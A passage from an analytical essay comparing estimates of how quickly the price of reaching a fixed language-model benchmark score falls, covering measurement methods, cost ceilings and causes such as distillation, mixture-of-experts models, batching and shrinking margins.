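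Even the quality-adjusted index can miss a steep fall in the price of a particular score, because it averages over the whole range of capability and counts a listing that nobody buys anymore as much as the cheapest one. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu weighted prices by the number of tokens customers bought, which raised the yearly decline from 7-fold to about 21-fold. The sample is small, but it suggests that buyers move to better-value models. Studies of the lowest price at a fixed score generally find much faster declines than Zhu does. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds a five- to tenfold decline a year, and an analysis by Epoch AI finds 9- to 900-fold.

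Zhu also checked the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones, and six of them behaved differently for models from different years. This could mean that some models had seen the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Zhu removed the six and recalculated everything. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new order, but the index fell more slowly:

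| How Zhu treats errors in the capability estimates | Yearly decline with all ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the range of plausible values (the method chosen in advance) | 0.51 (1.67-fold) | 0.34 (1.40-fold) |
| Statistical correction for the errors | 0.75 (2.12-fold) | 0.35 (1.42-fold) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (2.44-fold) | 0.38 (1.46-fold) |

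The difference is 0.40 under the statistical correction and 0.51 when the estimates are treated as exact. Under the method chosen in advance it is 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. The index can change this much even when the rankings agree almost perfectly, because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Removing the six benchmarks roughly halved β in the last two rows, so the same gain in capability counted for about half as much. These distances affect a score gap measured in points on a combined scale, but not a lag at a fixed score on one benchmark.

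All of these results are per token. The data can't show whether completed work became cheaper. Zhu's three indices of the price per completed task differ even in direction, and every interval includes zero. Calculating that price requires knowing how many tokens each model used at the time, but Zhu had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, to apply to all the earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the earlier version's result on this question.

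Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, divided models by price instead of adjusting for quality, and estimated how long the price per input token takes to halve in each tier:

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Price half-life | Equivalent yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.88-fold |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.56-fold |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.21-fold |

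These half-lives suggest that the best models stay expensive while the others get cheaper, but the evidence is thin. The three estimates use only 60 price records in total, and in the flagship tier, the trend accounts for just 3% of the variation in prices. The tiers are also a poor basis for a trend, because a flagship model whose price drops below $5 no longer meets the definition of a flagship. Du also applies the price limits inconsistently, listing GPT-4, at $30, as a flagship but including its price in the mid-tier trend. Above all, the models in a tier keep improving, so the flagship half-life is little help in estimating how long today's flagship score will stay expensive.

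### Dollar ceilings and relative ceilings

A ceiling can be a fixed amount, such as 10 cents per question, or a fraction of what the score cost when a model first reached it. If the price of a score falls by a factor of k each year, the two types give these lags in months:

fixed ceiling: lag = 12 × log(launch cost ÷ ceiling) ÷ log k

relative ceiling: lag = 12 × log(1 ÷ fraction) ÷ log k

In the earlier example of a tenfold yearly decline, the score that cost $100 at launch took two years longer to fall to 10 cents than the one that cost $1. If the ceiling were instead 10% of the launch cost, both would take one year, so rising launch costs wouldn't lengthen the lag.

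Fixed and relative ceilings can give very different lags, as the AIME results of Erol and colleagues show. Under a fixed ceiling of 10 cents per attempt, the lag at a score of 50% is zero, because o1-mini, the first model to reach it, cost 7 cents. The lag at 70% is 1.9 months, from o1 to o3-mini. If the ceiling is instead 10% of what the first model to reach the score cost, the lag at 70% is still 1.9 months, since o1 cost 52 cents and o3-mini about 2. But the ceiling at 50% drops to 0.7 cents, and none of the ten models reached that score for so little. The easier score then has the longer lag because the first model to reach it was already cheap.

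A relative ceiling is useful for measuring technical progress but less useful for judging access, since a drop from $100 to $10 doesn't help a buyer with 10 cents to spend. A fixed ceiling measures what that buyer can get.

### Which price counts

Prices change after release, so a lag should be calculated from the price on the date in question. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens when it came out in April 2025, according to Du's records. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used the same version in June, when it cost $2. An analyst who combines the June price with the April release date could end a lag about two months too early. A price cut can also end a lag without the release of a new model.

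Erol and colleagues' data have this problem. They list GPT-4o's input price as $2.50 beside its release date of May 2024, but Du lists it as $5 that month. The difference hardly affects their AIME trend, which consists mostly of the human expert's fee, but it would affect a lag measured with a ceiling between the two prices. Zhu avoided the error by recovering each month's prices from archived web pages.

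Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, and their prices differ. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1 in early 2025, according to Du. Erol and colleagues used Together AI, a hosting company that charged $7. In June 2025 another host, Fireworks, charged $3 for an updated version. For someone who only wants the lowest price, the cheapest provider is the right one to use. However, the same model can perform differently between providers, so the score and the price should come from the same one. A business that can't send its data to the cheapest host will face a longer lag.

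Posted prices can also be higher than what customers pay or lower than what the developer spends. Large customers negotiate private discounts, and Zhu warns that if those discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than the index. A developer may also sell at a loss to win customers. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy used to produce tokens, compared list prices in late April 2026 and found that American developers charged roughly 3 to 30 times as much for output as Chinese ones. DeepSeek's price for its Pro model included a temporary discount. *Position* lists subsidies as a possible reason for the gap, along with differences in quality, infrastructure and exchange rates, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

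Du argues that reasoning models can't be inherently expensive to run, because if they were, no company could profitably sell one at DeepSeek's price. That assumes DeepSeek was making a profit, which Du doesn't show.

A subsidized price should end a lag if it is the regular price, because buyers can get the model at that price. A short promotion shouldn't, because the score may become unaffordable again when it expires. Under a fixed ceiling, a subsidy can shorten the lag only if it applies to the cheap model or brings the first model to reach the score below the ceiling. Under a relative ceiling, a subsidy on the first model can lengthen the lag, because it lowers the launch cost and therefore the ceiling.

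## How fast the price of a fixed score has fallen

The price of a fixed score falls roughly 5- to 13-fold a year, according to the broadest recent estimates. Estimates for particular scores vary more widely, from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

| Source | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | November 2021 to November 2024 | Tokens | About 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | November 2021 to February 2025 | Tokens | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
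| WeirdML results | Mid-2023 to August 2025 | Tasks | About 65-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | Benchmark runs | 4.7- to 11.7-fold, depending on the benchmark |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | April to December 2025 | Runs of FrontierMath | About 5-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Questions | 13-fold |

At tenfold a year, a price halves about every 3.6 months. At fivefold, halving takes 5.2 months, and at 50-fold it takes 2.1.

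### Prices per token, 2021 to early 2025

The two oldest estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they measure the price per token rather than per answer and leave out reasoning models. Appenzeller looked for the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's Llama family. In November 2021 that was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later it was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, at 6 cents. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or tenfold a year. At a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, the price fell about 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year. Appenzeller warns that some developers may have trained their models on MMLU's questions, which would make a cheap model look more capable than it is.

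The price fell in jumps. OpenAI cut GPT-3's price to $20 per million tokens in September 2022. Six months later it released GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost $2 per million tokens and scored 68 on MMLU, compared with 44 for GPT-3.

In March 2025, Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and conversation. It treated each new record score on a benchmark as a threshold and listed every later model that reached the threshold at a new lowest price. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time, and the slope gives the yearly fall. For example, matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, and the fitted line gives a 40-fold fall per year.

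The much-quoted upper figure of 900-fold rests on very little. It belongs to GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond, and the line runs through just four prices:

| Model | Date | GPQA Diamond score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53% | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 56% | $6.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 61% | $2.19 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 |

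The 900-fold annual rate is extrapolated from a fall of about 62-fold in seven months. It also depends on the last data point, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored exactly the 53% it needed. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the next models to set record-low prices would have been DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same calculation would give about 150-fold a year. One point is well within the error of the test. When Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with those of Artificial Analysis for the same models, they differed by 2.9 points on average.

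### Costs per task and per run

On the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and August 2025. The exact figure depends on the type of regression. Ordinary regression, which puts all the error in the costs, gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 33-fold fall per year. Putting all the error in the dates gives 1.7 months, or about 145-fold per year. The two-month figure comes from a compromise that allows for error in both.

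The price of one score with a long history fell more slowly than that. Matching the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task with GPT-4 and, by August 2025, 0.14 cents with an open-weight Llama model. The price fell 430-fold in a little over two years, halving roughly every three months. The same analysis gives halving times of 1 to 2.4 months for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, but those results go back only about a year.

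*The Price of Progress* uses far more data. For each model, it multiplies the number of tokens Epoch AI recorded when running a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices come from archived Artificial Analysis pages dated April 2024 to November 2025. Each change in a model's price adds a data point, so GPQA Diamond has 138 data points from 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19 models.

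The study then fits this equation to each benchmark separately:

log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 75% to 90% counts for as much as going from 50% to 75%. The coefficient β₂ measures how the cost changes over time among models with the same score. If time is in years, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

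The main results use only models that were on the price-performance frontier when they entered the data. The AIME row uses a mock version of the contest:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold | 2.1 to 6.8 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold | 3.7 to 13.2 |
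| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold | 0.4 to 6.9 |

The frontier columns are the relevant ones for the affordability lag, because a lag ends with the cheapest model that reaches the score. A factor below 1 means the cost rose, so the SWE-bench Verified data are compatible with anything from a moderate increase to a 32-fold fall per year. Cached input accounts for much of the cost on that benchmark, and the study applies current cache prices to earlier dates because no record of the old ones exists.

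On GPQA Diamond, the price of some scores has fallen much faster than that of others, so a single regression, which assumes one rate for every score, doesn't fit. *The Price of Progress* divides the models into bands by score and tracks the lowest price in each. That price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. In the 40% to 60% band, it dropped too suddenly to be described by a steady rate.

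On FrontierMath, the cost of scoring about 27% fell threefold between o4-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, a rate of about fivefold a year. GPT-5.2 may not have been the cheapest model at that score by then, so the true fall could have been larger. In the same article, Epoch AI put the general trend at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

In a September 2026 Epoch AI publication, Roodman and Bye reported a faster fall, with the cost of reaching a given score dropping by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Zhu notes that the method also compares different effort settings and token budgets. A new lowest cost can therefore come from running a model at lower effort, as well as from a new model or a price cut.

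Roodman and Bye apply the 13-fold rate to the past five years, but the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the trend measured in the benchmark data from 2023. The evidence for the two years before that is coarser.

Costs fell 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) and 39% to 43% a quarter in games (7- to 10-fold a year). The decline also slows with time since a model first reached the score, from 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) at first to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

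Their best-known example, the 725-fold drop at 75% on GPQA Diamond, has problems at both ends. It starts with a cost of 30 cents per question for "o3" on January 31, 2025. OpenAI released o3-mini that day and didn't release o3 until April. The date suggests the model was o3-mini, but the cost looks high for it. At o3-mini's price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents buys about 68,000 tokens. Erol and colleagues spent only about 2 cents per attempt when they ran o3-mini on AIME problems. If the model was o3, the drop took about 15 months instead of 17.

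The example ends with GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.0004 per question. OpenAI released Luna on July 9, 2026, the same day Artificial Analysis published *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). About three weeks later, OpenAI cut the price by 80%, according to the newsletter Latent Space (2026). If the $0.0004 reflects the lower price, a question cost about $0.002 at launch, and the price had fallen about 145-fold by then. That is still 32-fold a year if the starting date is right, which is well above Epoch AI's average, so the example shouldn't be used in place of that average.

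Another 2026 estimate is close to that rate. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August, uses Artificial Analysis's cost per task. It estimates that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and finds that the decline is accelerating.

### Why the estimates differ

*The Price of Progress* gives three reasons why its figures are so much lower than Epoch AI's 2025 median of 50-fold: it counts the tokens each model uses, starts later, and includes almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

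The token counts probably matter less than they seem to. Epoch AI compared the price per token with the cost of running the benchmark for six of its trends and found that the two fell at similar rates. Where they differed most, the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the run fell 200-fold. This may not hold for reasoning models, whose token use varies much more.

Epoch AI found that prices fell fastest after January 2024. When it dropped all earlier prices, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. This conflicts with the suggestion in *The Price of Progress* that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the market's early days, so the later start doesn't seem to explain the difference between the studies. A slowdown after February 2025, when Epoch AI's data end, could still reconcile them.

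The small amount of data matters more. Each of Epoch AI's trends is based on four to nine prices, and many cover less than a year. With so few points, one cheap model near the end can multiply the estimated yearly rate of decline, as Phi 4 did.

The estimated rate also depends on which scores are included. Epoch AI takes the median of separate trends, one for each former record, starting at its launch price. The regression in *The Price of Progress* averages over old and new scores, including many that were already cheap when the data began. In its highest band, where the scores were recent records, the price fell 31-fold a year, much closer to Epoch AI's median.

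By February 2026, Epoch AI had become more cautious about the 2025 estimate, calling it less than ideal evidence because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to contamination and to developers tuning their models for benchmarks. If small, cheap models gain the most from such tuning, the price of a score falls faster than the price of the underlying ability.

Zhu's results are the hardest to reconcile with a 13-fold fall. Zhu's main index declines slowly partly because it averages over the whole market, but Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed capability, which is much closer to what Epoch AI measures. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this lowest price fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median. For models above the 75th percentile the factor was 2.3, but it ranged from 1.2 to 4.3 across Zhu's random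 draws of plausible capability values.

These figures are per token, and the number of tokens per answer may explain much of the gap. In the FrontierMath comparison, the price per token rose, but the cost of the run fell by about two-thirds. That is only one pair of models, and Zhu's data can't settle the question because they include token counts for just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

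### Whether higher scores fall faster, or only newer ones

Epoch AI's 2025 study and *The Price of Progress* both find that prices fall fastest for high scores. This may be because models reach the higher scores on a benchmark later, so the price data for those scores cover only the first months after a model reached them. If the price of every score falls quickly at first and then more slowly, high scores will seem to get cheaper faster even if the level of the score makes no difference.

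As a rough test, the table below tracks the price of four GPQA Diamond scores, using prices that Epoch AI published in 2025. One column compares the scores at the same age, and the other over the same dates.

| Score | First reached | Price fall in its first 7.5 months | Price fall from June 20, 2024 to February 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | March 2023 | None | 1.1-fold |
| 50% | November 2023 | 2.5-fold | 50-fold |
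| 53% | May 2024 | 62-fold | 50-fold |
| 56% | June 2024 | 33-fold | 33-fold |

At the same age, the prices of the two newest scores had fallen far more than those of the two older ones, so age alone can't explain the pattern. The level of the score doesn't explain it well either, because over the same dates the price fell about as much at 50% as at 53%, and somewhat less at 56%.

Only the 33% score differs much from the others in the last column. By June 2024 it already cost just 13 cents per million tokens, and almost nothing on the market was cheaper. All 21 of Epoch AI's trends start between $2 and $60 and end between 7 and 18 cents. The price of a score therefore falls very steeply if it starts high and cheap models match the score within months, but it has little room to fall once it is near the bottom. The level of a score seems to matter mostly because high scores start out expensive.

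How fast a score's price falls also depends on the calendar year. Epoch AI's table covers about two years of prices for each of eight scores that models had first reached by March 2023. Five of the eight prices fell faster in the second year, whereas most should have fallen faster in the first if age were the main influence. The price of GPT-4's score on MMLU, for instance, fell 2.5-fold in its first year and 83-fold in its second. For most of these scores, the second year was largely 2024, when prices dropped across the market. Epoch AI also found that the rates rose after January 2024 even for scores that models had reached earlier.

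Roodman and Bye also found a slowdown, over a longer period and using the price of whole answers. In their data, the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages, so the level can't be the cause. The effects of age and date are harder to separate, because a score gets older as time passes. That requires comparing scores of the same age in different years, and the 2025 table has too few of those.

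The evidence suggests that prices fall quickly more because a score is new and starts out expensive than because the score is high. The 31-fold rate for the highest band on GPQA Diamond is therefore a poor guide to how fast the price of the same scores will fall in their third year.

A decline that slows with age also changes the wait for an affordable model. Suppose the yearly rate slides from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over a score's first two years, evenly in logarithms, and then stays there. The wait depends on how far above the ceiling the score starts:

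| Launch cost divided by ceiling | Wait at a constant 13-fold a year | Wait if the decline slows with age |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 16 months |
| 1,000 | 32 months | 32 months |

With the slowdown, the first tenfold drop in price takes 7 months, the second takes 9 and the third takes 16. The 13-fold average therefore overstates the wait for scores whose prices start fairly close to the ceiling and understates it for those whose prices start more than a thousand times above it.

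## What makes an old score cheap

The price of answering a benchmark question is the product of four numbers:

price per question = tokens × active parameters × cost per token per active parameter × markup

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and its active parameters are the ones used to produce a given token. In an early analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, who wrote *The Price of Progress*, treat the number of active parameters as the most important factor in the cost of running a model, because both the arithmetic and the memory traffic grow with it. The price also depends on the markup, which is the price divided by the seller's cost.

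### Fewer parameters

A model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so halving the active parameters roughly halves the arithmetic needed for each answer. A smaller model is normally weaker, but developers can compensate by training it on more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model half the size can train on twice as much text with the same amount of arithmetic.

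Better training text also makes an old score cheaper to reach. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter those pages heavily and add text that other models wrote for the tasks developers care about.

Distillation goes furthest in this direction, because the small model learns directly from a stronger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of fixed quality keeps falling, though he offers this as an outsider's reading of the evidence rather than a measurement. When the best models improve, the small models that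 learn from them improve too, and reach scores that used to require a large model. Developers seldom disclose which models they distilled, so nobody outside the companies can directly calculate how much of the fall in cost comes from distillation.

A mixture-of-experts model reduces computation by sending each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. DeepSeek's large models have 671 billion parameters but use 37 billion per token, which Du equates with an 18-fold reduction in computation. The cost falls by less because the chips still have to store all 671 billion parameters. They also have to read most of them from memory when serving many customers at once, since different customers' tokens need different experts.

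*The Price of Progress* found that on GPQA Diamond, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the open-weight price-performance frontier at moderate and high cost. Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were the cheapest at low scores but leveled off at around 60%. The mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so their design may not fully explain their advantage.

### Fewer tokens

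Developers can also train a reasoning model to reach an answer with less reasoning. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. In the FrontierMath comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the saving came entirely from shorter output, which more than offset a higher price per token.

That example also shows how the causes can work against each other. A more capable model may need fewer written steps because it does more of the work within each token. If it needs more parameters to do so, each token costs more. The score then becomes cheaper only if the number of tokens falls by a larger factor than the cost per token rises.

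### Cheaper computing

Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips takes just under a millisecond to read all one trillion parameters of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The rack must repeat this for every new token, but a single reading can serve many customers if the rack handles their requests together, a technique called batching.

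For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI's idealized formulas give about 1,150 output tokens a second with one customer and a total of about 670,000 with 870 customers. Above 870 customers, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and adding more doesn't increase the total. A model with many users can therefore cost far less per token than an identical model with few.

Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to draft several tokens. The large model then checks the draft in one pass, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a rack's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

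These savings are smaller for agents, whose requests include a long record of earlier work. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million, one-fortieth as many, with inputs 16 times as long (128,000 tokens).

New chips lower the cost of each operation, but how much they help depends on the workload. Nvidia's GB300 racks do 50% more low-precision arithmetic than GB200 racks but read memory no faster, so they speed up processing long inputs more than writing answers.

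### Thinner margins

Sellers can also cut prices without any technical improvement, and increased competition gives them more reason to. Du estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026.

Du finds a sharp change in the price trend in May 2024 and interprets it as the start of price cuts driven by competition. GPT-4o came out that month at a sixth of GPT-4's original input price, and DeepSeek-V2 launched at $0.14 per million input tokens. But a new model can be cheaper because it costs less to run, because its seller accepts a smaller profit, or both, and the date of a price drop doesn't show which.

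### How much each cause contributes

*The Price of Progress* tries to separate the effects of shrinking margins, better chips and better algorithms on prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The study therefore treats the trend in open-weight prices as technical progress, and any faster decline among closed models as shrinking margins. It then removes the effect of better chips, using an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, or a factor of 1.43. It attributes the rest to algorithms, a category that includes better data and distillation.

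The table applies this method to models on the price-performance frontier. The competition row compares all models with open-weight ones, whereas the study compares closed models with open-weight ones.

| Factor by which the price falls each year | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight models) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
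| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Multiplying the rows gives the total, apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, where the rows add up to the total, algorithms account for 70% of the decline on GPQA Diamond but slightly less than half on AIME.

The two remainders are close, but both are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. The result also depends on using only frontier models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year. That is less than the chips alone should have produced, so the remainder drops to 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got worse. The frontier figure describes the best cheap models, which end a lag, rather than typical models.

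Open-weight prices can stand in for costs even if they include a markup, as long as the markup stays constant, because a constant markup cancels out of the trend. If hosting companies have been cutting their markups, or selling at a growing loss to win customers, the remainder is too high. Hosts also charge different prices for different speeds. To limit this problem, both of the group's analyses use the cheapest host for each model.

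The method also assumes that open-weight and closed models improve technically at the same pace. If closed developers have been getting more efficient faster, the method attributes their extra progress to competition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models fell only slightly further behind between October 2025 and early 2026. That suggests similar rates of progress in capability, but it is little evidence of what closed models cost to run.

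The chip adjustment may be the weakest step. Byrnes takes the same 30% figure to mean 30% more computing per dollar, which would make the divisor 1.3 and raise the remainder to about 3.5. A larger problem is that computing speed is a poor measure of how well a chip runs a model. Li's November 2026 analysis, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing therefore produced nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If chips had made the same extra contribution in 2024 and 2025 at no extra cost, the remainder for algorithms would fall from 3.2 to about 1.8. This is only an illustration, because Li studied a later period and didn't measure cost.

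The same MIT group's earlier analysis avoids the chip adjustment by comparing mid-2025 prices for old and new open-weight models, which could all run on the same hardware at that time. Gundlach and colleagues found yearly improvements of 3- to 4-fold with a regression, and about 12-fold on average when they tracked the cheapest model in each score band. Both figures are per token rather than per answer.

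Du, by contrast, finds that chips contributed nothing and attributes the entire decline to a residual. That residual includes everything the analysis didn't measure, such as lower margins, so it isn't good evidence that algorithms caused the decline. Threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate for the combined contribution of algorithms and data, but the evidence is also compatible with about half or twice that.

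### Training compute and running cost

Other researchers have measured how quickly the computing needed to *train* a model of a given capability falls. The older standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that it falls by a factor of three each year. That estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

In December 2025, Aaron Scher published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Scher set thresholds five points apart on the Intelligence Index. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them. The median decline in required compute across thresholds was 16-fold a year. The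 average, weighted by Scher's confidence in each threshold, was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

The individual lines range from 2-fold a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold at 45, and none is based on more than eight models. The 45 line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less compute about a week later. A week is too short for better algorithms to explain that difference.

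In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were responsible for the results. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold, and the critic conceded. Other objections remained. Newer models probably benefit more from contamination and from tuning for benchmarks. They are also more likely to be reasoning models, which reach a score with less training but more compute per answer. The method's results also range from 2 to 30,000, which is too wide to establish a precise rate.

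Scher accepted that last point and gave a personal estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. For one score, he predicted a 20-fold decline over the following year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. They disagreed more about whether the decline should count as algorithmic progress than about how large it would be.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied nearly the same method to a different capability scale and got a median of around 10-fold, but described the approach as unreliable and used it only as a check. In February 2026, after reviewing all of these estimates, Ho also settled on about 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. The range had hardly narrowed by August, when *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gave it as 3- to 60-fold.

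Even a 60-fold decline in training compute wouldn't make answers 60 times cheaper. When developers increase a model's size and its training text in proportion, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, but the cost of running the model grows only in direct proportion. The cost per token should therefore fall by the square root of the decline in training compute:

| Yearly fall in training compute | Implied yearly fall in cost per token |
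|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 60-fold | 7.7-fold |

So Scher's lower figure is fairly close to the threefold remainder for running costs. But the square-root rule fails when developers train small models for unusually long or distill them. DistilBERT took 3% of its teacher's training compute, a 33-fold reduction, but it had only 40% fewer parameters, which made it at most about 1.7 times cheaper to run. The usual way of counting also ignores the compute used to train the teacher.

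Reasoning can even make the two costs move in opposite directions. Scher compared two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart:

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 72 billion | about 3 billion |
| Training operations | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²³ |
| Output tokens on the Intelligence Index | 8.5 million | about 60 million |
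| Cost of running the Index | about $3.40 | about $38 |

The newer model used an eleventh of the older model's training compute and scored higher, but cost eleven times as much to run. It generated seven times as many tokens, and hosts charged more per token even though it had far fewer active parameters. Scher suspects that its real cost per token was lower than the older model's.

### Which causes can continue

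Competition can cut margins only until sellers charge what it costs them to run the model. If competition stopped lowering prices and the other causes continued at the rates measured for 2024 and 2025, a tenfold price drop would take 18 months on both benchmarks, instead of 11 on AIME and about 17 on GPQA Diamond, where competition mattered less.

Margins can also widen again. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing around 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. The demand figure is rough, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows the size of the models that produce those tokens.

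Serving software has limits as well. When Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 real test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their maximum arithmetic speed and 30% of their maximum memory speed. Perfect software could therefore speed up arithmetic by a factor of about 1.5 and memory access by about 3.3, although some of the lost memory speed is due to communication between chips, which software can't eliminate. Developers also save memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits but, as Byrnes points out, they can't go below one. Epoch AI's calculation already assumes four bits per parameter for Kimi K2.6, so using fewer bits could cut memory by at most another factor of four. Techniques that skip arithmetic, such as new model designs, aren't subject to these limits.

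Reasoning can't get shorter indefinitely either, because the model eventually has to write the answer, and an agent has to carry out the task.

Distillation and better data could keep lowering costs for longer, since developers can use each new frontier model to train the next small one. But Epoch AI thinks there is probably a minimum size for a good general-purpose agent, however well it is distilled, though no one has established what it is. *The Price of Progress* suggests a similar minimum for each expert in a mixture-of-experts model, which would explain why dense models are still the cheapest at low scores. Distilled models also tend to be less reliable outside benchmarks, so an old score may keep getting cheaper after the ability it is meant to measure has stopped getting cheaper.

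Some algorithmic gains may also depend on growing budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage was 6-fold at one small training scale and 26-fold with 30 times as much compute. A developer can therefore appear to make algorithmic progress just by training larger models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed and found that training efficiency improved only about 1.6-fold a year. Progress that comes from scale does less for the small models that make a score affordable.

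Better chips are the steadiest cause of falling costs, but also among the slowest. With costs falling 30% a year, better chips alone would take about six and a half years to make an old score ten times cheaper.

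## When the lag lengthens although prices fall

A new record score tends to cost more than the one before it, so a buyer with a fixed budget may have to wait longer for each new record even as the price of every earlier record falls. After Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given score falls 13-fold a year, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, described frontier models as "Smarter and cheaper." They are cheaper at any score that an older model had already reached.

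### The lag formula

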